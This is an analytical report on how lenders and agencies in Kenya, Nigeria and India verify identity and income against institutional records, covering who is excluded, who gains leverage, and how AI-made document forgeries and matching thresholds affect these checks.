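# Source-Data Verification in Weakly Documented Economies: Who Is Excluded and Who Gains Power

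## Documents, source data and economies with few records

Source-data verification means checking a person's claims against records that someone else already keeps, such as a bank's ledger, a telecom company's register of SIM cards or a national identity database. The older method is to inspect documents that the person provides. Lenders and government agencies have been moving from documents to records, partly because artificial intelligence has made documents easy to forge. Much of this shift is in countries where many people earn cash and appear in few official or financial records.

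A woman who sells vegetables at a market in Nairobi might want to borrow about $50 for stock. Her customers pay in cash or send money to her phone. A lender that relies on documents will ask for an identity card, proof of address (typically a utility bill in her name) and proof of income, which means payslips, bank statements or the papers of a registered business. She has an identity card, but the electricity bill goes to her landlord and she has none of these proofs of income.

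A lender that relies on source data asks a trader for her ID number, her phone number and her permission. Its software then requests her records from the bodies that hold them, and she may have an answer within minutes. This is also far cheaper for the lender. In *Financial Inclusion as a Path to Equality*, a paper for the Indian prime minister's economic advisers, Alok and Ghosh (2026) put the cost of signing up one bank customer in India at $15 to $23 before 2010, when staff collected and verified paper. Electronic identity checks cut it to between 15 and 50 cents. No bank could recover the old cost from the customer in their example, who opens an account with $1.20.

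A trader dealing with a clerk could offer a substitute for a missing document, perhaps a letter from the market committee or a neighbour to vouch for her, and the clerk could use some judgement. If a check against source data fails because her brother bought her SIM card or the identity database has her birth year wrong, nothing she carries will help, because the record she needs to change is on somebody else's computer.

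*Source data* are records that a checker reads directly from the body that created them, and a *source check* compares a person's claim with source data. A bank statement that the trader downloads and forwards is a document, because she could have altered it. The same statement is source data if the bank sends it straight to the lender. A *record holder* is the bank, telecom, mobile-money operator or government agency that keeps the source data and controls access to it. A *weakly documented economy* is one where many people have informal income and few or inconsistent official and financial records.

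### Identity, eligibility and repayment

A lender may turn a trader down because it doubts her identity, because she does not qualify for the loan, or because it expects her not to repay it. People often confuse these reasons, as do some companies that sell verification checks.

The *identity check* tests whether an applicant is who she says she is. The register must contain a person with the name, number and birth date she gives, and she must be that person rather than a stranger who has learned the number. Proving this second point takes something tied to the registered person, such as a fingerprint, her face or a code sent to her phone.

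Eligibility depends on rules about age, residence, income, or whether a claimant has already had the benefit. The record used to decide it may be separate from the claimant's identity papers. Alok and Ghosh describe how India's public health insurance scheme, Ayushman Bharat, automatically enrols households that a socioeconomic survey has classed as "deprived". A family with flawless identity papers can miss out because the survey misclassified it.

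Lenders usually express their estimate of how likely a person is to repay as a number called a *credit score*. Someone whose identity nobody doubts can still have a low score, or no score because she has a *thin file*, a record too short or sparse for a lender to judge her with confidence.

A government that gives every resident an ID number therefore helps with the identity question but does little to settle the other two. Conversely, two years of frequent mobile-money transactions may look like excellent evidence about repayment, but if the SIM card is registered to the borrower's brother, the records are formally evidence about him.

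Mistakes in identity checks also differ from mistakes in lending decisions. A *false rejection* is the refusal of a genuine or eligible person, and somebody can in principle prove it was a mistake, because the person really is who she said she was. Refusing a trader who would have repaid is harder to detect, because nobody can observe the repayment of a loan that was never made. A *fallback*, another way to be accepted when the main check fails, can help a person whose fingerprint will not scan, but it does little for a person with a thin file, who needs time and transactions to build a credit history.

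### The records in Kenya, Nigeria and India

Kenya's central system is M-Pesa, a mobile-money service that Safaricom, the country's largest telecom company, launched in 2007. A customer hands cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who credits it to an account tied to her SIM card. She can then send the money to another phone, pay a shop with it or withdraw it from a different agent. Safaricom's ledger records each transaction's time, amount and other party. Safaricom also keeps the SIM register, which links her number to a name and an ID number, so one company has evidence of both who a trader is and how money moves through her stall. Services like this are the basis for *digital credit*, which means small, short-term loans that software approves or refuses and that lenders pay out and collect by phone. More than 20 percent of Kenyan adults borrowed from a mobile-money provider in 2024, according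 to *The Global Findex Database 2025*, the World Bank's survey of how adults use financial services (Klapper, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

Nigeria has two identity numbers, and neither includes any payment history. The National Identity Management Commission, a federal agency, issues the National Identification Number (NIN) and stores a person's name, birth date, photograph and fingerprints with it. In *Tinubu Has Given NIMC Until End Of 2026 To Enrol Every Nigerian* (Akhimien, 2026), the head of the commission describes the NIN as a unique identifier that each person receives only once. The Central Bank of Nigeria and the commercial banks introduced the Bank Verification Number (BVN) in 2014. The Nigeria Inter-Bank Settlement System, a company owned by the central bank and the banks, runs the BVN database, which also holds biometrics and links a person's accounts at different banks. Someone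 who has never used a bank will normally have no BVN.

The NIN register grew from about 100 million people to more than 140 million in three years (Odoh, 2026, *NIMC Enrolment Hits Over 140m In Three Years*), and stood at 142 million in mid-September (Macdonald, 2026, *Nigerian president calls for 95% digital ID coverage by year-end*). Nigeria has more than 220 million people, so if the year-end target of 95 percent covers the whole population, the commission had to enrol at least 67 million more in fifteen weeks. At anything like its past pace, it will miss the target by a wide margin.

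India has split the work among several bodies. The Unique Identification Authority of India, a government agency, runs Aadhaar, a 12-digit number linked to a person's name, birth date, sex, address, photograph, fingerprints and iris scans. Banks can query it electronically, which cut the cost of signing up a customer to cents. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) belongs to the National Payments Corporation of India, a bank-owned non-profit company. UPI moves money instantly between accounts at different banks, free to payer and shopkeeper, and records each payment's amount, time and two parties. Alok and Ghosh report that monthly UPI transactions rose from about a million in October 2016 to nearly 20 billion by October 2025.

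The Account Aggregator network, which went live in 2021, connects the record holders to the lenders. Companies licensed by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, operate it. When a customer agrees, an aggregator carries her encrypted statement from her bank to the lender, and the rules forbid the aggregator to read or store it. This is an example of *consented data sharing*, also called open banking, in which a record holder must send a person's data to a third party when the person agrees.

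An Indian street vendor can build an income record that a lender will accept. Alok and Ghosh describe a government scheme, PM SVANidhi, that lends vendors 10,000 rupees (about $120) without collateral, then 20,000 and 50,000 as they repay. It also gives them up to 1,200 rupees a year in cashback for accepting payments by QR code, which in effect pays them to create the record that the next lender will use.

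The table gives figures from Klapper and colleagues for the three countries in 2024.

| Adults who (%) | Kenya | Nigeria | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| have an account | 90 | 63 | 89 |
| made or received a digital payment in the past year | 89 | 54 | 48 |
| own a mobile phone | 93 | 84 | 66 |
| used the internet in the past three months | 60 | 38 | 46 |
| borrowed formally in the past year | 38 | 9 | 15 |

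India is the exception in the table. The share of adults with accounts is almost as high as in Kenya, but only about half made or received a digital payment. India opened hundreds of millions of basic accounts from 2014 under a national programme, and Alok and Ghosh report that about 23 percent of them have had no transactions for over two years. An unused account may help to show that a person exists, but it provides almost no evidence about repayment, so the share of adults with accounts overstates how many people a lender could assess from source data.

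### People without an ID, an account or a phone

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the latest estimate in the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*, down from 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. More than half are children whose births nobody registered, so at most about 400 million are adults. Klapper and colleagues found that 95 percent of adults in low- and middle-income countries have an ID. Most of the gap is in Africa. Coverage is around 80 percent in Sub-Saharan Africa and below 70 percent in eight of the countries they surveyed, including Uganda, Tanzania and Mozambique.

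A person with a genuine ID card but no matching digital record passes a document check but fails a source check. The World Bank's *Global Dataset* estimated that in 2021 and 2022 at least 1.25 billion people had no digitally verifiable identity, compared with 850 million who had no ID of any kind.

Fewer adults have accounts than IDs. Klapper and colleagues report that 1.3 billion adults, or 21 percent of the world's adults, have no account, and that 52 percent of them live in the poorest two-fifths of households in their countries. About 900 million of the adults without accounts own a phone, according to the World Bank's *Mobile-Phone Technology Powers Saving Surge in Developing Economies* (2025), so about 400 million have neither an account nor a phone. Worldwide, 14 percent of adults have no mobile phone.

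Gender gaps in phone and ID ownership are much larger in some countries than in others. On average, 77 percent of women have an account against 81 percent of men, and women are 8 percentage points less likely to own a phone. Klapper and colleagues trace most of the phone gap in poorer countries to Bangladesh, Egypt, Ethiopia, India and Pakistan, where more than 300 million women have no phone. In Pakistan the gap is 65 points. In Niger, 43 percent of women and 63 percent of men have an ID, while many countries show no significant difference in ID ownership.

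Across low- and middle-income countries, 23 percent of phone owners use a SIM that is in someone else's name. In South Asia and in the Middle East and North Africa, women who own phones are at least 20 percentage points less likely than men to have the SIM in their own name. When the SIM is in another person's name, a source check on the phone number identifies that person, who may be a husband, a father or whoever bought the SIM.

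These records also depend on one another. To open a mobile-money account in Sub-Saharan Africa, a person typically needs an ID, a phone, and a SIM in her own name, which itself requires the ID. Klapper and colleagues found that only 26 percent of the region's adults without accounts have all three. Getting the ID often requires paper documents. At least 90 of the 175 countries in the World Bank's dataset require everyone to show a birth certificate to register for an ID, and 46 percent of adults without an ID in low-income countries named documentary requirements as a reason. Source checks have therefore largely moved the document problem to enrolment.

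The survey figures probably overstate slightly how many records people have. The Findex teams left out areas that were insecure or very thinly populated, where people are likely to have fewer records than those interviewed. In Senegal, the excluded areas hold 18 percent of the population. The teams interviewed about 1,000 adults in most countries, which gives a margin of error of roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points.

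### Exclusion and leverage

The questions that matter for anyone writing rules about source checks are which genuine, eligible or creditworthy people the checks shut out, and who gains *leverage*, the ability to set terms because the other side has no practical alternative.

Who gains power from source-data verification gets less attention than who is excluded by it. A worker can show a payslip to ten lenders without asking anyone, but Safaricom in effect controls a Nairobi trader's payment history. If that history is the only evidence of her income, she can borrow only from the lenders Safaricom lets see it, on whatever terms they offer, and those lenders depend on Safaricom too. Consented data sharing is meant to give her something closer to the control a worker has over a payslip.

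Registering more people can reduce exclusion but increase institutions' power over those who remain unregistered. When two-thirds of a country's people have an ID number, a bank that insists on one loses a third of its possible customers, so it has some reason to keep another way to verify identity. When 95 percent have one, the bank can drop the alternative and lose few customers, and the remaining 5 percent have nowhere else to go.

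## Why forged documents push checks towards source data

Lenders that stop accepting documents shut out people who have genuine papers but no matching record, so their reasons matter. The usual explanation, that AI has made documents too easy to forge, is partly right, but a Kenyan lender was already judging borrowers by their phone records about ten years before the public had image generators that could produce a passable identity card.

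### Documents as evidence

An identity card is evidence because the person named on it can get one much more easily than anybody else. When a good forgery takes a specialist several days, few impostors will have one, so a lender who sees a convincing card can be fairly sure who the customer is. If anyone can make a convincing card in a minute, the lender learns almost nothing from it, because honest applicants and impostors will both have one.

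Yuriy Nazarenko, a Ukrainian forger, told Cox (2026) in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* that he used to edit passport scans by hand and could spend up to a week on one. He then made templates, and later a website called OnlyFake, which filled in a customer's details automatically. A fake cost $15 and the customer needed no skill. According to *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty To Selling More Than 10,000*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, customers generated about 10,000 fake IDs between 2021 and 2024 and could buy them in packages of up to 1,000. The images could pass at least some real checks. 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where AI Neural Networks Churns Out Fake IDs* describes how a reporter used one in 2024 to pass identity verification at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

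A $15 fake costs nearly a third of the $50 that the trader in Nairobi wants to borrow, so a thief who needed a new one for every loan would make little from loans of that size. If fakes cost nothing, even the smallest loans are worth stealing.

In India the cost of forging an identity card has already fallen close to zero. In 2025 Harveen Singh Chadha, a technology worker in Bengaluru, used Google's image model, Nano Banana, to make an Aadhaar card and a PAN card (the tax department's identity card) for an invented man called Twitterpreet Singh. The columnist Bordoloi says the cards had government logos, photographs and QR codes. A picture on social media doesn't prove that a bank would have accepted them. But Indian hotels photocopy Aadhaar cards, airport guards compare them with the holder's face, and Bordoloi complains that people mostly check the card by eye instead of against the database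 behind it. A query to that database should have exposed Twitterpreet Singh at once.

Police in India have also brought cases over documents allegedly made with ChatGPT. In Mumbai, they told a court that a man had faked a Prime Minister's Office ID to impress people, according to Hindustan Times' *Mumbai man used ChatGPT to fake PMO ID ‘to boost social standing’* (2026). A case in Baramati, near Pune, is more relevant to welfare offices. It involves an income certificate for a woman's ration card, according to the Marathi outlet Pudhari News (2026). Income certificates are used to show eligibility, and Aadhaar holds no income data, so an Aadhaar query would not have exposed the alleged forgery.

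### Looking harder at the picture

Lenders could keep accepting documents if they could reliably spot fakes. Some forgeries are cruder than they first appear. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested a range of image models and examined their output as a document specialist would. The models got the layout and colours right, but they smoothed over security patterns, garbled tiny print and gave engraved portraits the texture of a digital photo. The paper concludes that the risk "may be overestimated".

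This is less reassuring for a lender that works by phone, because a market trader applying for a loan sends a phone photo, often a poor one. Vinogradov concedes that blur, compression and bad lighting hide the details a specialist needs, and that some verification services seem to look mainly at general appearance. Vinogradov also picked examples to illustrate the problems and did not measure how often a fake gets through.

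Das, C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, tested nine publicly available detectors on 136 images of genuine documents and on photographs of 140 printed fake ID cards made with the help of generative editing. At their standard settings, the detectors accepted between 24 and 37 percent of the fakes. When set strictly enough to accept only 1 percent of fakes, every detector rejected more than 70 percent of the genuine documents.

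The table applies GPT-5's results to an imaginary lender with 100,000 applicants, 1,000 of whom have fake cards. GPT-5 had the lowest error rate when the researchers balanced the two kinds of mistake.

| Share of fakes let through | Fakes accepted (of 1,000) | Genuine applicants refused (of 99,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 37% (standard setting) | 371 | about 5,800 |
| 10% | 100 | about 26,200 |
| 5% | 50 | about 32,000 |
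| 1% | 10 | about 77,500 |

No lender could work with the results in the bottom row. But the test was small, the detectors had never seen these card designs, and newer models may do better, though forgers will have newer models too. Companies with large private collections of real cards also do better than these public tools, according to Das and colleagues. Still, stricter document inspection wrongly rejects more genuine applicants who have worn cards and cheap cameras.

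For now, the local script that usually appears alongside English on an Aadhaar card helps Indian checkers spot forgeries. Das and colleagues found that image models reproduced text correctly in 98 percent of attempts in English but only 6 percent in Bengali. I would not base a policy on this gap lasting.

A record sent directly by the institution that holds it avoids the problem of forged documents, because the applicant never handles it. A forger can put any figure on a bank statement but cannot choose what the bank's computer sends to the lender. To change that data, a fraudster would have to break into the bank's systems, bribe an employee or spend months staging real transactions, and an image generator would not help with any of these. A chip in an identity card offers some of the same protection, because it carries cryptographic proof that nobody can copy from the card's appearance.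 Das and colleagues point out, however, that reading a chip requires special equipment, which makes it unsuitable for many remote checks.

### The international standard

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets anti-money-laundering standards that countries write into their own rules. Its Recommendation 10 requires financial institutions to identify customers with "reliable documents, data or information from independent sources". A bank can therefore comply by checking either documents or data records. FATF allows simpler checks on low-risk customers.

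AI makes it harder for a photo of a document to count as "independent" evidence under the standard. The government that issues an identity card is independent of the trader, but she sends the lender the photo of the card from her own phone. The photo is independent evidence only if she could not have made it herself. A reply from the ID database does not have this weakness, so as forgery gets easier, the standard favours source data more, even though its wording stays the same.

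FATF's late-2025 *Horizon Scan* covers AI and deepfakes, which are synthetic video, audio or imagery that convincingly imitates a real person. It draws on a meeting of officials in June 2025. In one unnamed jurisdiction, criminals collected stolen identity documents, merged the victims' details with their own and used these "hybrid" identities to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. In a separate fraud there, a finance chief sent $25 million to criminals after a video conference with what appeared to be senior executives. Elsewhere, fraudsters used deepfakes to get through identity checks on cryptocurrency wallets. Europol, the EU's police agency, told FATF that ready-made AI tools now let low-skilled offenders commit frauds that once took expertise.

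FATF gives three reasons to expect more AI-assisted identity fraud: institutions increasingly rely on faces and video to identify customers, many anti-money-laundering systems cannot detect synthetic media, and cross-border finance makes remote identification harder. The evidence comes from police and regulators' accounts, which name no countries and give no totals. These accounts establish that such fraud happens, but give little indication of how often, or whether it affects a lender making $50 loans in Nairobi.

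### Figures on AI-made documents

Most of the figures in circulation on document forgery come from companies that sell identity verification. The most quoted is from Sumsub, which found that AI-made fake documents rose 195 percent worldwide between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, according to TechRadar's *Synthetic ID document fraud is exploding worldwide thanks entirely to Generative AI*. Without a starting number, that could mean 100 cases becoming 295 or 100,000 becoming 295,000. Sumsub also reported that traditional forgery fell 82 percent in Africa. African forgers may have switched to AI, or the company may have become better at recognising AI-made fakes or readier to call a fake AI-made.

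Other vendors' figures measure different things. Shufti's *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts identity fraud at 22.49 percent of cryptocurrency verifications in the first half of 2026, but that figure covers every kind of identity fraud, in an industry that attracts fraud. Das and colleagues cite a survey by Forrester and Experian in which 69 percent of organisations in India considered their identity checks inadequate against AI-made documents. Experian sells fraud checks, and the survey measured how worried organisations were, not how many forged documents they received.

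Official figures are lower, and they don't isolate AI-forged documents either. City of London Police counted 956 AI-linked frauds of all kinds in 2025/26, up from 193, according to a headline alongside AMLP Forum's *FATF reports progress in strengthening global defences against money laundering*. That is a tiny number in a country where fraud accounts for more than 40 percent of all crime (FATF 2026), although many victims would have no way of knowing that AI was involved. The firmest figure for forged IDs is the 10,000 OnlyFake images, but prosecutors did not attribute them to AI in their statement. Vinogradov suspects that the site relied mainly on templates and used AI in a supporting role, which fits Nazarenko's own account of how the site began.

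AI-made forgeries are easy to produce and probably increasing fast, but nobody outside the verification companies has a good idea how many of them lenders receive.

### What came before AI

M-Shwari, a savings and loan service that Safaricom and a Kenyan bank launched in 2012, scored borrowers on their mobile-money and phone records. Many of its customers had no payslips or bank statements, so M-Shwari used source data in place of the missing documents, and forgery was hardly a factor.

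The same is true of much of the system. Nigeria's BVN dates from 2014 and India's Account Aggregator network from 2021. FATF issued guidance on digital identity in 2020, citing the growth of online payments and the move of financial services online. OnlyFake started at around the same time as the Account Aggregator network, and Nazarenko added generative AI only later.

Lower costs alone would probably have pushed checks towards source data. According to figures from Alok and Ghosh, electronic identity checks cut the cost of signing up an Indian bank customer by a factor of at least 30. Even if forgery stopped, no lender making $50 loans would go back to paying staff to read paper documents, and customers used to an answer within minutes would not welcome the delay. Regulation also encouraged the shift, since banks had to identify their customers anyway and governments were building databases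 that made this cheap.

AI probably matters more where lenders still rely on documents. An Australian mortgage applicant typically has payslips and bank statements, which are easy to imitate. *Experian’s fraud chief says AI documents ‘near impossible’ to detect* (Tchetchenian, 2026) reports a warning that AI-made documents are rapidly changing how mortgage lenders assess risk. The warning comes from a company with a product to sell, but the claim is plausible, and AI forgery could be the main reason for these lenders to switch to source data.

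In Kenya, Nigeria and India, I expect AI to do most of its damage to the fallback checks used when a database query fails. For example, a lender might then accept a photo of the ID card. As fakes improve, more impostors will use this route, giving the lender good reason to close it. That would shut out people whose card is genuine but whose record is missing or wrong. The vendors' figures can't test this prediction because they cover fakes but not what happened to honest customers.

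### Frauds that pass a source check

A check on a name, ID number and birth date succeeds whenever the details are genuine, even if they are stolen. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) reports that Socure, another verification company, says offenders are exploiting genuine identities to evade traditional checks. This is unsurprising, because real people's details become more valuable when invented identities no longer get through.

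A false entry in the register does more harm than a forgery that fools one lender, because every lender that queries the register gets the same wrong information. Most registers start from documents such as birth certificates. If a forged certificate fools one enrolment clerk, it produces a genuine record that later source checks will accept. Joshi reports in *Persons enabling foreign nationals to get fake Aadhaar, PAN cards* that the Bombay High Court has ordered India's Aadhaar authority to produce the papers submitted in a case about foreign nationals and fake Aadhaar cards. The case follows a 2018 raid, so forged papers were a problem for registers before image generators arrived. Cheap forgeries make the problem worse, particularly for agencies in a hurry, such as Nigeria's, where a year-end target leaves clerks little time to examine papers closely.

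Hijacked accounts pass the check because their data are real. According to Sumsub, 76 percent of fraud now happens after a company has accepted the customer. Someone who takes over the Nairobi trader's phone account has her number and two years of her payments, and can use them to borrow. She may find out when the lender asks her to repay the loan.

Lenders try to stop both stolen identities and hijacked accounts by asking for a live picture of the applicant's face and comparing it with the photo on record. Deepfakes matter here because a face video from the applicant's own phone is in effect another document the applicant supplies. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed 17 face-swapping tools and found only five that could work in real time, judging by documentation and websites rather than tests. The review covers tools collected by April 2025, so more of them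 can probably do it now.

An agent who scans the applicant's face or fingerprint on the agent's own device is much harder to fool this way. But then the lender needs agents again, and the trader has to leave her stall to see one.

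## How a check against source data works

A loan application that takes the customer a few minutes can involve half a dozen organisations. Suppose the vegetable trader, Hassana Bello, works in Lagos, where verification companies publish what their software sends and receives. She types her name, birth date, phone number and National Identification Number (NIN) into a lender's app, photographs her face and taps a button to agree to the checks. The table shows what happens next, though lenders vary the order and some skip steps.

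| Step | Who asks | Who answers | What the asker sends | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the record | Lender, often through a verification company | National ID register | ID number | "Not found" |
| Compare the person | The same | The register or the verification company | Name, birth date, face | "False" beside a field, or a score that is too low |
| Match the phone | The same | ID register or telecom | Phone number | Somebody else's name |
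| Fetch the payment history | Lender, or a go-between | Bank or mobile-money operator | Proof of consent | No account found, or no reply |
| Return an answer | Applicant | Lender | Nothing more | A refusal, often without a reason |

### The ID number, the name and the birth date

A Nigerian lender can buy the first check from a company such as QoreID, which verifies the details with the National Identity Management Commission (NIMC). QoreID's instructions for programmers, *NIN(with NIN)*, require only the 11-digit number, a first name and a last name. The birth date is optional, and if the lender leaves it out, a stranger who knows Hassana's name and number would pass. The sample reply shows an exact match and includes the register's own record, with the person's birth date, address, phone number and photograph. It also gives the number of commercial and digital banks that have checked the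 same number in the past twelve months, so the lender gets some idea of where else the person has been applying.

In India, a bank sends a customer's Aadhaar number with the details it wants to check and gets back only "yes" or "no", under the *Aadhaar Authentication API Specification* (2019) of the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI). To get the record itself, the bank uses a separate service, described in UIDAI's *Aadhaar e-KYC API*. If the customer authorises it, UIDAI sends her basic details and photograph with a digital signature.

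The simplest way to compare two names is to require that they be identical. UIDAI's exact match ignores capitalization, but the applicant must give every word of her name in the order she gave it at enrolment. "Bello Hassana" would fail against "Hassana Bello" even though every letter is correct.

An approximate match produces a score, and the lender chooses a *threshold*, the lowest score it will accept. A sample reply in *Basic NIN Verification*, from another Nigerian company, Payvessel, gives a name match of 96 percent, with separate results for birthday, gender and phone number. Companies calculate these percentages in different ways. One common method counts the letters someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one name into the other, and divides by the length of the longer name.

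This method handles Hassana's case badly. Her name comes from Arabic, and an enrolment clerk might have spelled it "Hasanah". Turning "Hassana Bello" into "Hasanah Bello" takes two changes in 13 characters, for a score of 85 percent. Her brother's name, Hassan Bello, differs by one letter and scores 92 percent. A lender with a threshold of 90 would reject Hassana's own record and accept her brother's. Lowering the threshold to 80 would accept both records, so the lender would need another field, such as the birth date, to tell them apart.

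UIDAI allows little loose matching. Its specification lists a "partial" match for names in English but fixes the match value at 100. It also includes a phonetic comparison for names in Indian scripts, which should help with transliteration, but lenders can use it only if their licence allows it.

Checks on birth dates can reject genuine people where many have no birth certificate. UIDAI labels each date as verified, declared or approximate. If a clerk guessed 1 January 1988 for a woman who later told her bank she was born in 1986, neither the full dates nor the years match. UIDAI also lets a lender check only whether a person has reached a certain age, and she would pass a check for age 18 with either date. A lender that only needs to know that a customer is an adult should use the age check, because it rejects fewer genuine people.

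### Choosing a threshold for faces

Software that compares faces also gives a score. The sample reply in Youverify's *Verify National Identification Number (NIN)* sets the threshold for a match at 80. A lender that raises its threshold accepts fewer impostors (*false acceptances*) but rejects more genuine customers whose photo on record is old or whose phone takes poor pictures.

Suppose 100,000 people apply to a lender and 1,000 of them are impostors. In this invented example, the software refuses 3 percent of genuine applicants and accepts 3 percent of impostors at a threshold of 80. At 90, it refuses 10 percent of genuine applicants and accepts 0.5 percent of impostors. Moving from 80 to 90 stops 25 more impostors but turns away 6,930 more genuine applicants. If each impostor would have taken $50, the stricter setting saves the lender $1,250, but it loses money overall if the average genuine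 customer is worth more than about 18 cents.

A digital lender therefore has good reason to be lenient on small loans, at least until a regulator fines it for accepting impostors. An agency that pays out large grants, or whose officials are blamed for fraud but not for refusals, will tend to be strict. Neither the lender nor the agency takes into account the harm a refusal does to Hassana.

### The phone number

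A lender can check a loan applicant's phone number in two ways. Sending a code by text message shows whether she has the phone with her, and comparing the number with the SIM register shows whether it is in her name. If her brother bought the SIM in his own name, she passes the first check and fails the second.

Some lenders may search by phone number. QoreID's *NIN (with Phone Number)* describes such a search, which returns up to 46 items from the ID record. If Hassana's number is on her brother's record, the lender gets his name, birth date and photo, and her live picture will not match the photo.

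Checking the name on the SIM can exclude far more people than the other steps. A lender that required it to match the applicant's ID would turn away the nearly one in four phone owners in low- and middle-income countries whose SIM is in someone else's name, however good their ID records were. Accepting the text-message code alone would let most of them through, but would also let in anyone who had stolen or borrowed the phone.

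Nigerian telecoms also resell lapsed phone numbers, and *Identity confusion* (Umeh, 2026) describes the trouble this causes for buyers who think their number is new. The new owner can inherit the old owner's links to other records, and a bank may still have the number on file for the old owner.

### How India's Account Aggregator network fetches a bank history

An Indian trader's payment history would probably travel through the Account Aggregator network. The lender sends a request to an aggregator, a licensed go-between, and the trader logs in on the aggregator's page with a code sent to her phone. In a stage called discovery, the aggregator asks the banks she has chosen whether they have accounts under her number. Her bank texts her a second code to link the account it found, and she approves the request.

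Her approval becomes a standard electronic record. Under rules the Reserve Bank of India (2025) issued in November 2025, the record must state her identity, the data requested, the purpose, the recipients and an expiry date. The bank checks the record, digitally signs her statement and sends it to the aggregator, which passes it on. The rules require banks to reply in real time. She can withdraw all or part of her consent and see who has received her data. If the aggregator's version of the statement differs from the bank's books, the bank's books count as correct. That makes sense for transmission errors, but it does not help a customer whose bank made the mistake.

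A check can fail at many points. Sahamati is the network's industry body, and the Reserve Bank recognised it as the network's self-regulatory organisation in June 2026. Its presentation *Account Aggregator Ecosystem* (2025) describes them. All 12 public-sector banks were sharing data by July 2025, but only 2 of about 1,500 urban cooperative banks were. Savings accounts qualified only if they had a single holder, so a woman who saved only in a joint account with her husband had nothing to share. If a lender asks for accounts at two banks under one consent and one bank fails to deliver, the whole request fails.

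A shared phone stops the process at discovery. When several customers of a bank share one number, the bank cannot tell which of them is asking, and the technical standard requires it to reply "not found". A 2023 case study by Sahamati shows how these customers' failed requests can disappear from the statistics. One of India's largest public-sector banks was completing between 0 and 77 percent of discovery requests, depending on the aggregator. A month later the figure was 100 percent for all four aggregators. The bank had fixed its firewall and its overloaded connections, but the biggest gain came from correcting its replies about shared numbers to "not found". The study aimed to reduce only faults on the bank's side, and it did not count "not found" as one. Requests from customers who share a phone were apparently moved from the failures to the successes, although these customers still could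 not get their bank statements this way.

Even a bank that performs well fails to deliver data for a fair number of requests. Sahamati's *Dashboard 3* sets targets of more than 85 percent for successful discovery, less than 5 percent for missed notifications that data are ready, and less than 5 percent for failures to prepare the data. If failures were independent, a bank that only just met all three targets would deliver data for 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 77 percent, of requests. If one consent covered accounts at two such banks, the chance of receiving data from both would be about 59 percent.

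### How much people use the network

Customers had linked 208 million accounts to the network by July 2025 and more than 310 million by September 2026, according to Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026). That is only about 11 percent of the 2.8 billion accounts available for sharing. In the financial year to March 2026, lenders used the network for 36.8 million loans worth 3.82 trillion rupees, or 8.4 percent by value of India's lending to individuals and small businesses. At the institutions Sahamati covered, about 18 percent of the loans went to first-time formal borrowers, though some of them might have got a loan without the network.

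The average loan was about 104,000 rupees, twice the largest loan that India's scheme for street vendors offers. The network seems to serve people a good deal better off than street vendors, and part of the reason may be the data it carries. Sahamati's *Open Finance* (2024) estimates that about 50 million of India's 65 million small businesses are informal, with little or no reliable paperwork, and that the evidence of their finances is mostly in UPI payments, mobile wallets and phone or utility bills. The network covers UPI payments from a bank account because they appear on bank statements, but the Reserve Bank's list of shareable records doesn't include wallets or bills.

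By June 2026, lenders and other users had made more than 1,972 million consent requests, and the network had fulfilled 493 million, or one in four (Sahamati, *Varta*, 2026). The share was 27 percent in December 2023 (Kapoor and Goyal, *Open Banking Systems for Enhancing Financial Access*, 2024), so it has not improved as the network has grown. Not all of the unfulfilled requests are system failures. Some customers change their minds, and a customer who succeeds on the third try counts as three requests and one success. But if only a quarter of requests succeed after five years of operation, a lender would be unwise to make this the only way to apply.

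Customers may hardly notice that they are sharing data. In a survey reported in *Trust and Awareness Will Be Key for Open Finance Adoption in India*, by the financial inclusion research group CGAP, 29 percent of recent loan applicants recalled an offer to share data this way and 10 percent recalled accepting. A managing director of the State Bank of India, the country's largest bank, has complained that most customers do not read the fine print before they consent (Free Press Journal, *SBI managing director expresses concerns over mechanism to obtain single consent*, 2025). People can use a service without remembering its name, but those who don't know what they agreed to are unlikely to withdraw their consent later.

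### What the lender learns, and what the applicant learns

UIDAI sends separate error codes for wrong personal details, a wrong fingerprint, a suspended number and a fault in its own computers. The code for personal details covers name, gender, birth date, age, phone and email together, but another part of the reply shows which of these matched, so a lender that decodes it can tell the applicant what to fix. UIDAI's *Data and Downloads* suggests a message asking the applicant to re-enter the details in question.

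Youverify's sample reply is easier to misread. The top line is "success", which means only that the query ran. The status is "not_found" because the search turned up no record. Yet the first name, last name and birth date are each marked "false", which looks like a mismatch. A lender whose software reads only those three lines would treat a woman with no record as if she had given false details.

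### Four checks in a row

Suppose Hassana has to pass four checks, and each one passes 97 percent of genuine people. If failing one check doesn't change a person's chance of failing another, the share who pass all four is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 88.5 percent. Together the checks stop about 11.5 percent of genuine applicants, nearly four times the 3 percent that any single check stops.

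For many of these people, check failures are not independent, because the records depend on one another. One wrong entry in the ID register can cause every later check to fail. If failures were completely dependent, the same 3 percent of applicants would fail every check. The table compares this case with full independence for 10,000 genuine applicants.

| | Failures independent | Same people fail every check |
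|---|---|---|
| Stopped if they must pass all four | 1,147 | 300 |
| Stopped if they may fail one | 52 | 300 |
| Fail all four | almost none | 300 |

A lender that reported only its overall refusal rate would look better in the second column, but the 300 people refused there fail every check. Letting applicants fail one check would admit about 95 percent of the people refused in the first column and nobody refused in the second. Applying to another lender does not help the 300 either if it queries the same register.

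Real failures fall somewhere between the two. A lender could find out where by recording which checks each person failed, instead of only counting failures at each step. Retries would also help, because someone who got a text code wrong will probably pass the second time, while someone whose birth date is wrong in the register will fail until somebody corrects it.

### When the register does not answer

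All of this assumes that the register is working. *BVN VERIFICATION API* (2026), from the outage tracker Pingoru, lists a major failure of QoreID's check on Nigeria's Bank Verification Number (BVN) on 2 October 2026, another on 10 September, and a failure of the NIN check on 13 August.

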